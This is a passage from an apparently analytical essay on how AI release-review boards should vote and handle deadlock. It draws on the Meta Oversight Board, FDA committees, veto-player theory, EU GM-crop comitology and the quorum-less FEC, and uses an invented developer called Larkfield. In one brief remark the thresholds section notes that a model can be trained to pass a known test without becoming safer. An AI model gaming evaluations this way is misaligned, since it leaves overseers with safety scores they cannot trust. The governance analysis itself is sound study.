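While the board considers a case, Meta's own decision stands. If Larkfield, the invented developer from section 1, copied that rule, it could release its model and then wait up to six months for a ruling on whether the release was acceptable. An approval body would instead need to keep the model unreleased until the reviewers agree, so the delay would fall on Larkfield. The board has 90 days to decide, three times the review period in the US executive order of June 2026, and the industry had resisted a period longer than the order's.

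The division between binding rulings and nonbinding recommendations is a bigger obstacle. Meta agreed to be bound by rulings on single posts but kept the final say over its rules and software. If an AI company copied this arrangement, reviewers could bind it on a single chatbot answer but only advise it on whether to release the chatbot. Reviewers who approve releases would need binding power over the kind of decision that Meta has kept for itself.

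Evidence is also harder to get for a model than for a post. Five people can read a post in a minute, and most of their disagreement will be about what it means in context. To judge a model, Larkfield's reviewers would depend on tests, many of them run by Larkfield, and if the company could refuse requests for information, as Meta can, it would control much of what they knew. Random panels would make this worse, since a panel reviewing a model's knowledge of pathogens might not include Boris, the only biologist. One fix would be to reserve a seat for an expert on the main danger, similar to the rule that one panelist must come from the affected region.

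Releases suit this kind of board better than posts in one respect, because there are far fewer of them. Meta's Oversight Board has issued about 40 rulings a year since January 2021, covering a tiny sample of Meta's decisions, while a single developer makes far fewer than 40 major releases a year. A board working at the same rate could review every major release if each took no more work than a post, but a release would probably take more.

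Circulating drafts is also worth copying, but if a dangerous model would do much more harm than a delay, three or four worried members should be enough to send an approval back, instead of a majority of the whole board. According to the five-year report, companies should also ask an oversight body for input while they are still designing a product, when changes are easier to make. But reviewers who helped design the safeguards may find it awkward to reject them later.

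### When every reason passes but the release fails

The Oversight Board's panels vote on the result and then write down the reasons. This can put a group in a strange position. Suppose three reviewers are judging the model under Larkfield's rules, which allow a release only if the tests were valid and the safeguards are adequate.

| Reviewer | Were the tests valid? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release? |
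|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Dalia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's decisions contradict one another even though each reviewer's views are consistent. By two votes to one, the group accepts that the tests were valid, accepts that the safeguards are adequate, and refuses the release, although valid tests and adequate safeguards are all that a release requires. If Larkfield asks what it should fix, the group has no answer that a majority supports.

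Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved that on connected questions like these, no voting procedure, majority or otherwise, can meet four requirements at once: work for any consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight, treat every question by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A body has to give up one, and in practice it usually stops treating the questions alike. If it votes on the premises (the tests and the safeguards) and lets the conclusion follow, Larkfield may release the model, but if it votes only on the conclusion, Larkfield may not release it.

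When a release has to meet every condition, voting on each condition separately is never stricter than voting on the release itself. If a majority supports the release, that same majority must accept every condition, but different majorities can accept each condition even when most reviewers oppose the release. As a rough example, suppose each of three reviewers independently judges each condition correctly 80% of the time.

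| State of the model | Released by votes on premises | Released by a vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One condition fails | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Both conditions fail | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the premises approves about ten more of every 100 models that meet both conditions than voting on the conclusion does, and about two and a half more of every 100 that fail one. Section 4 combined the stakes and the share of unsafe proposals into a number, $\beta$. If every unsafe model fails exactly one condition, premise voting is better when $\beta$ is below 4, and conclusion voting is better when it is above 4. Section 4 used a $\beta$ of 11, so these three reviewers should vote on the conclusion.

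More conditions make premise voting riskier. If a third condition required Larkfield to have a working plan to withdraw the model, each of the three reviewers could reject a different condition. Every condition would then pass by two votes to one, and the group would release a model that all three reviewers would have refused individually.

Premise voting also tempts people to misreport their views. Boris thinks the tests were valid, but he can see that the release will go ahead if he says so. If he votes that they were invalid, Amara is the only one who supports them, and the release is blocked. A vote on the conclusion gives him no reason to misreport, because he can vote against the release directly.

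A drawback of conclusion voting is that reviewers can refuse a deployment without agreeing on why. Amara, Boris and Dalia could turn down every version of the model for a year while Larkfield fixes one problem after another. The best compromise is probably to vote on the conclusion but also record each reviewer's view of each condition. Larkfield would then know that one more vote on either the tests or the safeguards would be enough. The Oversight Board does something similar when it publishes concurring and dissenting views with a ruling.

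### Voting in turn or all at once

Discussion can lead reviewers to agree because they learn from each other, or because nobody wants to be the only one who disagrees. Some evidence on the second reason comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These panels of outside experts vote in public on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but FDA officials make the decision.

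The members used to vote one after another. In about 2007, the FDA switched to simultaneous votes because it worried that early votes were swaying later ones. After the vote, the members state how they voted and explain why.

In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), the economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used the switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to look for herding. Herding is hard to detect because experts who heard the same evidence should often agree even if nobody copies anyone else. Simultaneous votes show how much members agree when they can't see one another's votes. Newham and Midjord combined this with the order of the sequential votes in a statistical model that separates the evidence everyone shared from each member's own assessment. They found that some members followed earlier voters under the sequential procedure.

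How much this matters depends on whether one counts the members willing to follow others or the votes that change. There can be many more of the former, because members who already agree with their colleagues have no reason to change their votes. The comparison also rests on a single change of procedure, and the mix of drugs and experts may have shifted around the same time.

In an invented example, Larkfield's five reviewers vote in turn, with the same accuracy as in section 4, and release needs three votes. If the first two agree, the other three copy them. If the first two disagree, the others vote on their own evidence. Unsafe models pass 7.3% of the time, a fairly small increase from 5.8% when everyone votes independently. But an unsafe model wins all five votes 4% of the time, up from 0.03%. A unanimous approval is about 20 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, down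 from 1,845 times, because the last three votes add no evidence to the first two.

So herding may distort the margin of a vote more than its result. This is a particular problem for an advisory committee, because officials will reasonably treat a vote of twelve to nothing as stronger evidence than a vote of seven to five.

Simultaneous voting is easy to run and has few drawbacks, but it doesn't stop members from influencing each other during the discussion. A confident chair who speaks first can lead others to adopt the same view. The written record of findings suggested in section 4 would help here too, if reviewers completed it before the meeting and explained any later change. A reviewer persuaded by a good argument could easily explain why she changed her mind.

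### Thresholds fixed in advance

Reviewers can also agree on a standard before they know whose side it will help. Larkfield's five reviewers might agree in March that its filter must stop 99% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens in a test that Boris designs. If the filter scores 97% in June, nobody can decide after seeing the result that 97% is good enough.

There is decent evidence that committing to criteria in advance restrains individuals. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. Participants tended to attach more importance to whichever qualifications the man had. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning about the candidates. A reviewer who likes the developer, or badly wants to use the model, could shift the criteria in the same way without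 noticing. But the experiment concerned individual judgements about hiring, which are very different from five experts' judgement of an AI model.

Thresholds work best for what people can measure. OpenAI's head of safety systems described the choice over GPT-6.1 Astra as a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and a numerical threshold for that is hard to set in advance. A developer can also train a model to pass a known test without making it safer. A threshold covers only the dangers someone thought of, so it is safer to use it as a minimum requirement for every model than as a promise to approve any model that meets it.

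### A written safety case

The safety case that Google DeepMind's framework requires for some models could also help reviewers find which part of an argument they disagree about. In a good one, the developer starts from a claim such as "this model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon", divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. Boris and Dalia both voted no, so they appear to agree. With a safety case, they would discover that each accepts the part that the other rejects, and they might persuade each other.

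The main evidence comes from other industries and is mixed. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, but it is hard to tell how much of their safety record is due to the documents. In the best-known failure, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who produced it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and treated the exercise as paperwork.

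An AI developer that has spent heavily on a model will be inclined to assume it is safe. Larkfield's board could ask one reviewer to write the opposing case, explaining how the model might cause a disaster despite the evidence that it is safe. This would take one expert a few weeks and give the other reviewers something to compare with Larkfield's case.

### Conditions attached to approval

A condition can win a reviewer's vote by removing their objection. Boris accepts the tests but not the safeguards. If Larkfield agrees to screen requests about pathogens before release, and this satisfies him, he joins Amara and the model has two votes out of three, without anyone having to persuade Dalia about the tests. Conditions are less useful when a reviewer objects to the evidence itself, because a safeguard can't make an invalid test valid, although reviewers can order a new test.

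The Oversight Board's warning screens, a third option besides removing a post or leaving it up as it is, are a modest example. In 2023 Meta removed a video of a kidnapping during the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October, then restored it behind a warning screen after the board took up the case. The board overturned the original removal and supported the warning screen, which let people see newsworthy footage without coming across it unprepared. With only two options, the panel would have had to give up one of those aims. Panels deliberate in private, so outsiders can't tell how often the third option has kept a member from dissenting.

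The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 also ended with commitments from Anthropic. But that was a bargain between a company and a government department, so it is better evidence that conditions can end a standoff than that they help reviewers agree.

Conditions also let a divided group postpone its argument. Reviewers tired of a dispute may accept a promise vague enough to satisfy everyone, and then nobody checks whether the company keeps it. The Oversight Board has learned to guard against this by having its staff track Meta's response to each recommendation and ask for proof that Meta has carried it out, instead of relying on the company's announcements. Larkfield's reviewers would do better to insist on conditions the company can meet before the release. Once the model is out, and especially if anyone can download it, the reviewers can complain about a broken promise but may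 have nothing left to withhold.

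## Do veto points work in AI review as they do in legislatures?

Larkfield's reviewers must agree before its model goes into use, much as the House, the Senate and the president must agree before most bills become law in the United States. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of how such requirements affect legislatures. It explains quite well why reviewers who disagree will find it hard to move away from the default outcome, but it explains less well why they disagree and what they can do after a mistake.

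### Veto players

George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a *veto player* as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The US Senate is a veto player, although no single senator is. Larkfield's five-member board is one veto player if it decides by majority, but contains five if its decisions must be unanimous.

In veto player theory, a proposal can replace the status quo only if every veto player prefers it. Political scientists call the set of such proposals the *winset*. If it is empty, nothing changes. In a deployment review, the status quo is the outcome that applies if the reviewers reach no decision.

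Suppose three reviewers are deciding how widely to release Larkfield's model, on a scale from 0 (nobody may use it) to 10 (anyone may download it). Amara prefers 2 (a small trial), Chen prefers 5, and Emil prefers 8. Each accepts any proposal closer to their own preference than the default is.

If the default is 0, Amara accepts only levels below 4, because 4 is as far from her preference as 0 is. Chen and Emil would accept those levels too, so if all three must agree, they can approve access up to 4. If the default is 10, Emil accepts the narrowest range, only levels above 6, so the three can agree on anything from 6 up. The reviewers' preferences are the same in both cases, but Larkfield gets at most 4 when the default is 0 and at least 6 when it is 10.

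The table shows what happens under unanimity when the reviewers are closer together or further apart.

| Reviewers prefer | Possible if the default is 0 | Possible if the default is 10 | Defaults they cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | Up to 8 | From 2 up | 4 to 6 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | Up to 4 | From 6 up | 2 to 8 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | Up to 2 | From 8 up | 1 to 9 |
| 2 and 8 | Up to 4 | From 6 up | 2 to 8 |

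Reviewers whose positions are further apart can agree on less. The last row leaves Chen out, and the results don't change, because anything that suits both Amara and Emil also suits Chen, who is between them. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he shows that this also holds when players disagree about several questions at once, as long as one player's position lies within the area that the others' positions enclose. The number of veto points can therefore be misleading, since Larkfield might get through seven like-minded committees more easily than two that disagree.

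The last column matters after an approval too. Tsebelis argues that courts have more freedom to interpret laws when legislators are too divided to overrule them, and the people who carry out reviewers' decisions could gain the same freedom. Suppose the three reviewers approve access at 4, and Larkfield's staff read the terms so loosely that access drifts to 7. Amara and Chen want to go back to 4, but Emil prefers 7. If a correction needs all three votes, Emil can block it and access stays at 7.

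### Evidence from real legislatures

Tsebelis first tested the theory on labour laws in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He reported in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) that governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws, though the study covered only 75 laws.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, ran a much larger test. They read more than 1,000 country reports and counted about 5,600 economic and social reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. They used election manifestos to measure the distance between the most extreme parties in each government. Across all governments, this distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. But among coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left, the predicted number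 of reforms fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as the distance grew from smallest to largest.

This makes sense because other kinds of government don't give every member a real veto. A coalition with more votes than it needs can pass a law over one member's objections, and a minority government also needs support from the opposition, which the researchers hadn't counted as a veto player. Tsebelis's smaller dataset had shown the same pattern, so it is probably not due to chance.

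A count of veto points in AI review should include only the bodies whose refusal would stop a deployment. The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI was formally a veto point in 2022, but Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India that year without its approval.

The American evidence is more awkward for the theory. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled the branches of government as when one party controlled them all. Tsebelis attributed this to the filibuster, because most major bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and the majority party usually needs some of its opponents' votes anyway. But Howell, Adler and colleagues, in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, examined all 17,663 public laws of the period and found that divided government did reduce the number of landmark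 laws. The pattern Tsebelis explained may not exist. The theory is also less informative than it looks, because it can accommodate both results.

The comparison with the filibuster is useful because a voting rule can be stricter in practice than on paper. If a charter requires a majority of all members, every absence raises the share needed among those present. With a quarter of the members away, more than two-thirds of the rest have to agree, and with half away, no vote can pass. A reviewer who would never approve any model has a similar effect. If one of five reviewers always votes no, a rule requiring three of five votes in practice requires three of the other four.

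### Who makes the proposal

Under majority rule, any level between 0 and 10 beats either default, because Chen and Emil both prefer it to 0, and Amara and Chen both prefer it to 10. The default and the reviewers' preferences therefore no longer determine much of the outcome, and whoever makes the proposal has most of the power. If the default is 0 and Amara can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, she gets 2. In the same position, Emil would get 8, and Larkfield, if it wants an open release, could get 9.9, because Chen slightly prefers that to 0.

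Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled votes on local budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can either accept it or fall back on a level of spending fixed by law. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get them to accept.

On the access scale, Larkfield can win a majority for almost 10 if the default is 0, but only for almost 8 if it is 2 and almost 6 if it is 4. A total ban can therefore lead to the most permissive outcome, even though it looks like the most cautious default, because it leaves Chen with no fallback she likes. Romer and Rosenthal found the same paradox in taxation, where voters could be better off if the official could levy a modest tax without asking them. They suggested testing the theory in Oregon, where a school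 district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916.

Reviewers can weaken the proposer in several ways. If anyone may propose amendments, Chen's 5 should win, because it beats every other level by two votes to one. Reviewers can also reject an offer and wait for a better one. Romer and Rosenthal considered only a single vote, but a developer that loses money every week will probably come back and ask for less. The body can also require unanimity, which limits Larkfield to 4 when the default is 0.

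When release is the default, the developer has no reason to propose anything. Unless someone else has the right to put a restriction to a vote, the reviewers' votes have very little effect.

The proposer has even more power if it can also choose the fall-back. The US Commerce Department did roughly this in June 2026, when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic and lifted it after Anthropic made several commitments. With its best models offline, Anthropic might well have accepted harsher terms.

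A power to delay can also work like a veto. Tsebelis notes that the British House of Lords, which cannot block most bills, has defeated some by delaying them until an election. A model loses value as competitors catch up, so a reviewer who can only impose a 30-day wait still has bargaining power.

### The cost of agreement and the cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people should have to agree to a collective decision. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which decisions will come up. A stricter rule makes it less likely that others will outvote her and do something that hurts her, but it also means more time spent bargaining. That time rises steeply near unanimity, when each member can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions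 and bargaining.

With invented costs for a body of five, the calculation might look like this.

| Approvals needed | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Two | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Three | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Four | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Five | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Requiring four approvals is best here. If the decisions mattered a quarter as much, every number in the second column would be a quarter as large, and three approvals would be best. If they mattered ten times as much, unanimity would be best. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a simple majority is not inherently better than other rules, and that the most dangerous kinds of decision should require stricter ones.

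The similar conclusion in Section 4 depended on reviewers making mistakes, but this argument holds even when nobody is mistaken. For example, even when a farmer and a factory owner both understand a water bill perfectly, one of them still loses.

One important assumption of the argument fails in AI review. Unanimity reduces the cost of being outvoted to zero only if everyone the decision could hurt has a vote. Requiring all five of Larkfield's reviewers to agree to a deployment protects only those five people. A hospital has no vote, even though the model could later help someone attack its network, so the cost in the bottom row should be well above zero.

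The political scientist Douglas Rae raised an older objection against Buchanan and Tullock. A person can suffer because others refuse to act, and requiring unanimity makes that more likely. If Larkfield's model would help doctors diagnose a disease, wrongly blocking it would harm patients too.

### Too many rights to refuse

In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), the law professor Michael Heller described Moscow shops that stood empty after the fall of communism while traders sold goods from metal kiosks outside. Several agencies held rights over each shop. One could lease it, another could collect the revenue, and another could decide who occupied it. A trader needed all of them to agree, and often they didn't. Heller called this an *anticommons*, a resource that goes to waste because too many people can exclude others from it.

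Buchanan and Yong Yoon turned the idea into a simple model of a car park in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000). Suppose 60 drivers would use a free car park, and each dollar added to the price deters one of them. A single owner earns most by charging $30, which fills 30 spaces and brings in $900. If two owners each sell a separate permit and drivers need both, each owner does best to charge $20. The total price is then $40, only 20 drivers come, and the owners earn $800 between them. With five owners, the total price is $50, ten drivers come, and the owners earn $500. Each owner ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its price, so even the owners end up worse off.

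Something similar could happen if five bodies each attach conditions to Larkfield's deployment. One requires three months of biological tests, another an outside audit, and a third a new filter. Each condition is reasonable alone, but together they cost more than the product would earn, so Larkfield drops the product even though no body has refused it. A single body that considered the total burden could avoid this, which is an argument for having the reviewers decide together instead of one after another.

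But the anticommons argument assumes that use is good. Everyone in Moscow would have gained from an open shop, whereas a model may be unused because it is dangerous. The incentives also differ, since the car park's owners profit from the price they charge, while a properly independent reviewer gains nothing from requiring an extra test.

The kiosks may matter more than the shops, because they show that trade continued elsewhere. Similarly, a developer that cannot get approval for public release may use its model more heavily inside the company, and its potential customers may switch to a model they can download freely. Neither outcome is necessarily safer than the deployment the reviewers blocked.

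### The 2026 case for institutional vetoes

Most of these theories treat vetoes as obstacles to something useful. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Subramanyam Sahoo and three co-authors take nearly the opposite view. They focus mainly on military uses of AI research, which they argue go ahead because nobody has the authority to stop them.

They give three reasons why ethics reviews without a veto fail. Responsibility is spread over so many people that each can blame someone else. An institution that turns down military money loses the contract to a less scrupulous rival. And paperwork can replace action, because an organisation that has documented its concerns may feel that it has dealt with them.

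The proposed remedy is a committee with the legal power to block the transfer or deployment of a technology, though not the research itself or its publication. It could act only on dangers defined in advance, such as weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would review each veto every year. Committee members, faculty members and representatives of affected communities could all start a case, so the committee would not have to wait for the institution to propose something.

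The argument about rivals is the strongest of the three. A company that holds back a model on its own loses customers, but if a veto applies to every company, none of them gains by being reckless. This argument holds only if the veto covers competitors, and a veto by a committee at one university does not.

The paper's mathematical model shows what would follow if a veto worked, but gives no evidence that one would, because it assumes the veto's effect. The model multiplies three quantities to get the share of harm prevented: how thoroughly people document risks, how enforceable responsibility is, and how much restraint they show. With six organisations, complete documentation and the paper's default settings, enforceability is about 0.13 and restraint is 0.15, so ethics reviews prevent about 2% of the harm. Adding a veto sets enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the user assumes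 the veto enforces. If the user enters 0.8, the share of harm prevented is 80%, the same value as the input.

#### Capture and excessive blocking

Sahoo and co-authors accept that a government might use a veto to suppress inconvenient research, but they think the alternative is no governance at all, "with certainty of ongoing militarization". This overstates the choice, since disclosure rules, liability and ordinary licensing conditions also exist. Their safeguards, especially published reasons and appeals to an independent board, are a better answer to the risk of misuse.

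How easily someone can capture a review body depends on the voting rule and on whether they want a release approved or blocked. If release needs all five of Larkfield's reviewers, a developer that wants an undeserved approval has to win over all five, but a competitor that wants to keep the product off the market needs only one. If the competitor has an independent 10% chance of winning over each reviewer, it has a 41% chance of blocking release under unanimity but less than a 1% chance under majority rule. Individual vetoes therefore protect well against the developer but poorly against anyone who profits from delay.

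The paper's design limits excessive blocking because the sample committee from section 1 needs five of eight votes to block a project. If its members were as accurate as the independent reviewers in section 4, it would wrongly block about one safe project in 2,300 and let through 5.6% of unsafe ones. The paper estimates that reviews would take 30 to 60 days, which it describes as modest for research that lasts years, but that would be a long delay for a company about to launch a product.

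The same voting rule undermines another of the paper's aims, which is to give the people most exposed to military AI real power, with objections that can "block projects rather than merely inform them". They get two of the eight seats on the sample committee, so they need three other members to block anything. But if either of the two could block a project alone, their mistakes would stop at least 19% of safe projects at the error rates above. Whether they should have that power depends partly on whether they are there to judge the danger or to speak for the people who face it.

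### Representing interests and estimating risk

When a legislator from a farming district votes for farm subsidies, she is representing her voters' interests, and a compromise with a legislator from the city is a fair way to settle their conflict. AI reviewers, however, mainly estimate risk. If one reviewer thinks a model could help someone attack a hospital and another thinks it couldn't, one of them is wrong, and a compromise between them may produce a decision that neither view supports.

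This changes what a person in the middle contributes. In Tsebelis's theory, a legislature can ignore a player like Chen, who is "absorbed" because her position is between Amara's and Emil's. But if Chen has run her own tests, her estimate is evidence that the other two should take into account, and a review body that dropped her would lose a third of its information.

It also means that reviewers have a better way to resolve a disagreement than bargaining. Suppose a new test settles part of the question and the three reviewers' preferences move from 2, 5 and 8 to 4, 5 and 6. With a default of 0, the highest level they can all accept rises from 4 to 8. Legislators can learn from evidence too, but tests can't resolve disagreements that come from competing interests, such as those over farm subsidies.

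But reviewers also differ in how much risk they accept, and that difference is much more like a conflict between legislators. Amara and Emil might both estimate a 1% chance that the model will contribute to a serious attack within a year. If Amara would accept up to 0.1% and Emil up to 2%, they vote differently even though they agree on the risk. Two other reviewers might both accept up to 0.5% but estimate the risk at 0.2% and 3%. Both pairs split their votes, but more testing would help only the second pair agree.

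An oversight body can ask each reviewer for two numbers, an estimate of the risk and the highest risk they would accept. The answers can show whether reviewers disagree about how large the risk is or about how much risk is acceptable. Most people will find the numbers hard to give, and a cautious reviewer may inflate her estimate to get the result she wants. Even rough answers would help the body decide whether to order another test.

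The two numbers should also come from different people. A biologist is better able than a member of the public to estimate whether a model helps with pathogens, but has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. An elected legislature could set the acceptable level and leave the reviewers to judge whether a model meets it. Representatives of affected communities have their strongest claim to a vote on the acceptable level, but their knowledge of how people use a system in practice can also help in judging the model.

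### Trading votes and facing elections

Legislators can escape some deadlocks by trading votes. For example, one who badly wants a new port can vote for another's farm bill in return for a vote for the port. Buchanan and Tullock saw advantages in this because it lets people who care a lot about one bill give way on others.

Reviewers have much less to trade than legislators do. A developer makes only a few major releases a year, and trading votes across them would make the votes unreliable as evidence of whether each model is safe. If Boris votes with Amara to refuse a coding model he considers safe, in return for her later vote to refuse a biology model, the body may block a safe product. Without such trades, reviewers could find it harder to reach unanimity than legislators with the same range of views. Reviewers can still bargain over conditions on a single deployment, as section 5 described.

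Elections can also break deadlock, because voters can replace a government that cannot agree. Angelova and colleagues found that new governments make more reforms when they differ more from their predecessors. The predicted number rose from about 18 a year at the smallest difference to 25 at the largest. Members of an AI oversight body, by contrast, keep their seats until their terms end, and if the body is well designed, nobody can remove them for how they voted. A board whose members prefer 2, 5 and 8 could therefore remain stuck for years.

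*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* suggests that research communities could elect the members of veto bodies, which would make them more accountable. But a reviewer who wants to be re-elected has a reason to vote as her electors wish, even when the test results support the opposite decision. Fixed, staggered terms seem a better compromise, since they bring in new views without putting a reviewer's job at risk over any one vote.

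### A release that nobody can repeal

A parliament can repeal a bad law, although it cannot undo the harm already done. Reviewers can effectively reverse a bad approval only while the developer controls access to the model (see section 1). Once Larkfield has published its model for anyone to download, even a unanimous vote to reduce access from 10 to 6 would have little effect. Sahoo and co-authors similarly concede that websites hosting AI models cannot stop users from copying a model and passing it on.

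In veto-player theory, the same players can move policy in either direction if they agree. In AI review, publishing a model for download cannot be undone, so it is reasonable to require more agreement for moves towards open release than for moves away from it. Larkfield's charter could require four of five votes to publish the model for download, three to offer it through the company's own servers, and two to suspend it for a fortnight. Without the time limit, two captured or overcautious reviewers could keep a good product off the market.

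Approvals could also expire. Suppose the reviewers agree on access at 4 with no end date, and later evidence persuades Amara that even 4 is too high. If any change needs unanimity, she cannot lower it without Emil's agreement. If the approval lapses after six months and the default returns to 0, Larkfield has to satisfy her again. That would give her much more influence, but a hospital that relies on the model could lose access every six months if the three reviewers fail to agree.

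## What happens when reviewers cannot agree?

A deadlocked body still produces a result because its rules set a default outcome. If the US Federal Election Commission ties on whether to investigate a campaign, it does not investigate. If the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ties on a new electricity rate, the rate can take effect. When the European Union's member states deadlock over a genetically modified crop, the decision passes to the European Commission, which usually approves the crop.

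### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

A company needs EU authorisation to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, the Commission drafts a decision, and a committee with a representative from each member state votes on the draft. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote.

The committee can approve or reject a draft only by a qualified majority. LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) gives this as 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so at least 15 of the 27 countries must vote the same way. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the result is "no opinion", and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out what happens next.

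1. If the committee approves the draft, the Commission must adopt it. If the committee rejects the draft, the Commission normally can't adopt it.
2. After "no opinion", the Commission may usually adopt the draft. It may not do so if the draft concerns certain subjects, including health and safety, or if more than half of the member states oppose it.
3. A blocked draft can go to an appeal committee, where the same countries vote under the same rule. The Commission can also amend the draft and try the first committee again.
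4. If the appeal committee rejects the draft, the Commission can't adopt it. If there is still no opinion, the Commission may adopt it, even if most countries voted against.

In one pair of appeal votes, 15 of the EU's 28 member states at the time opposed a GM cotton and 16 opposed a GM maize, according to Greens/EFA's *GMOs again fail to secure Member State support*. Neither group was large enough for a qualified majority, so the European Commission could approve both.

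EU member states consistently deadlock on GM crops. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten GM authorisations adopted in 2024. In all ten, both the first committee and the appeal committee reached no opinion, and the Commission then adopted the draft. The Commission's other committees on health and food safety issued 1,066 positive opinions that year and never deadlocked. In 2018, all 12 drafts on health and consumer policy that went to appeal also ended in no opinion, and the Commission adopted 11 acts after those votes, according to Parltrack.

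These deadlocks delayed the applicants. The ten authorisations took two to four and a half months from the first vote to adoption. The authorisation of another GM crop, which the European Commission (2025) approved over the Parliament's objection, took nearly seven months.

#### The renewal of glyphosate

The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire on 15 December 2023, and the Commission proposed to renew it for ten years. The member states failed to reach an opinion on 13 October and again on appeal on 16 November. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) names Spain, Poland and Sweden among the countries in favour, while only Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against. Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained. Those five have more than half of the EU's population, so neither side could reach the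 required 65% without some of them.

The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval until December 2033, with conditions that included a ban on spraying crops to dry them out before harvest (Farmers Weekly, *Glyphosate relicensed for 10 years after EU vote stalemate*). It relied on the Food Safety Authority's assessment, which had found no critical areas of concern (EUbusiness). Member states could still restrict glyphosate at home.

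The deadlock let the Commission choose between adopting its own proposal and letting glyphosate lose its approval by doing nothing. This gave it more power than the proposers in section 6, who needed at least a majority to accept their offer. Abstaining was convenient for governments, because they could get the renewal without voting for it.

#### Attempts at reform

In 2017 the European Commission proposed four changes to the procedure because, it said, member states were avoiding responsibility by abstaining or not attending. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Reform of the Comitology Regulation* (2021), the changes included making "no opinion" less likely on appeal, allowing a further appeal meeting of ministers, and making each country's vote public. One way to make "no opinion" less likely is to stop counting abstentions, which would have turned the glyphosate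 vote into a clear approval by the member states themselves.

The Parliament adopted its own version in December 2020, by 429 votes to 85 with 182 abstentions. Negotiations then stalled because governments had little reason to give up a procedure that spared them unpopular votes. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Maastricht University's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) reports.

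### Ties and empty seats at the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a penalty, write a rule or issue an advisory opinion. Congress set it up this way after Watergate to make enforcement impartial, since neither party can use the commission against the other without at least one vote from outside the party. But three members can block action against their own party's candidates by voting no. IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms* (2026) reports that party-line deadlocks were becoming more common before the commission lost its quorum.

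A departure left the Federal Election Commission with three members on 30 April 2025. President Trump had already fired one commissioner without replacing her, and another resigned that October, according to NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* (2025).

CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reports that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) closed 180 enforcement cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the year before it lost its quorum. From May 2025 to October 2026, it resolved no cases and approved no penalties, and its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. When two members of Congress asked for help in keeping AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterms, a commissioner replied that the FEC "cannot proceed". Another member of Congress couldn't get a formal answer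 on whether she could spend campaign money on childcare.

The election commission's staff still publish campaigns' financial reports, and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. But by December 2026, 95 cases were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*. If the limit passes, those campaigns will escape civil penalties even though nobody voted to clear them.

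People who file complaints can sue the FEC for failing to act on them, but the commission needs four votes to defend itself. In April 2026 it had to tell a court hearing one such suit that it had no quorum (FEC, *Notice of Lack of Quorum*, 2026).

Trump has nominated two Republicans, who would bring the commission back to four members. As the commission's chair, Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that six members would be best, "but we'll take four". With two Democrats and two Republicans, though, the four-vote rule would let any one member block an investigation, so the FEC might regain its quorum and still enforce very little.

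### When a tie means approval

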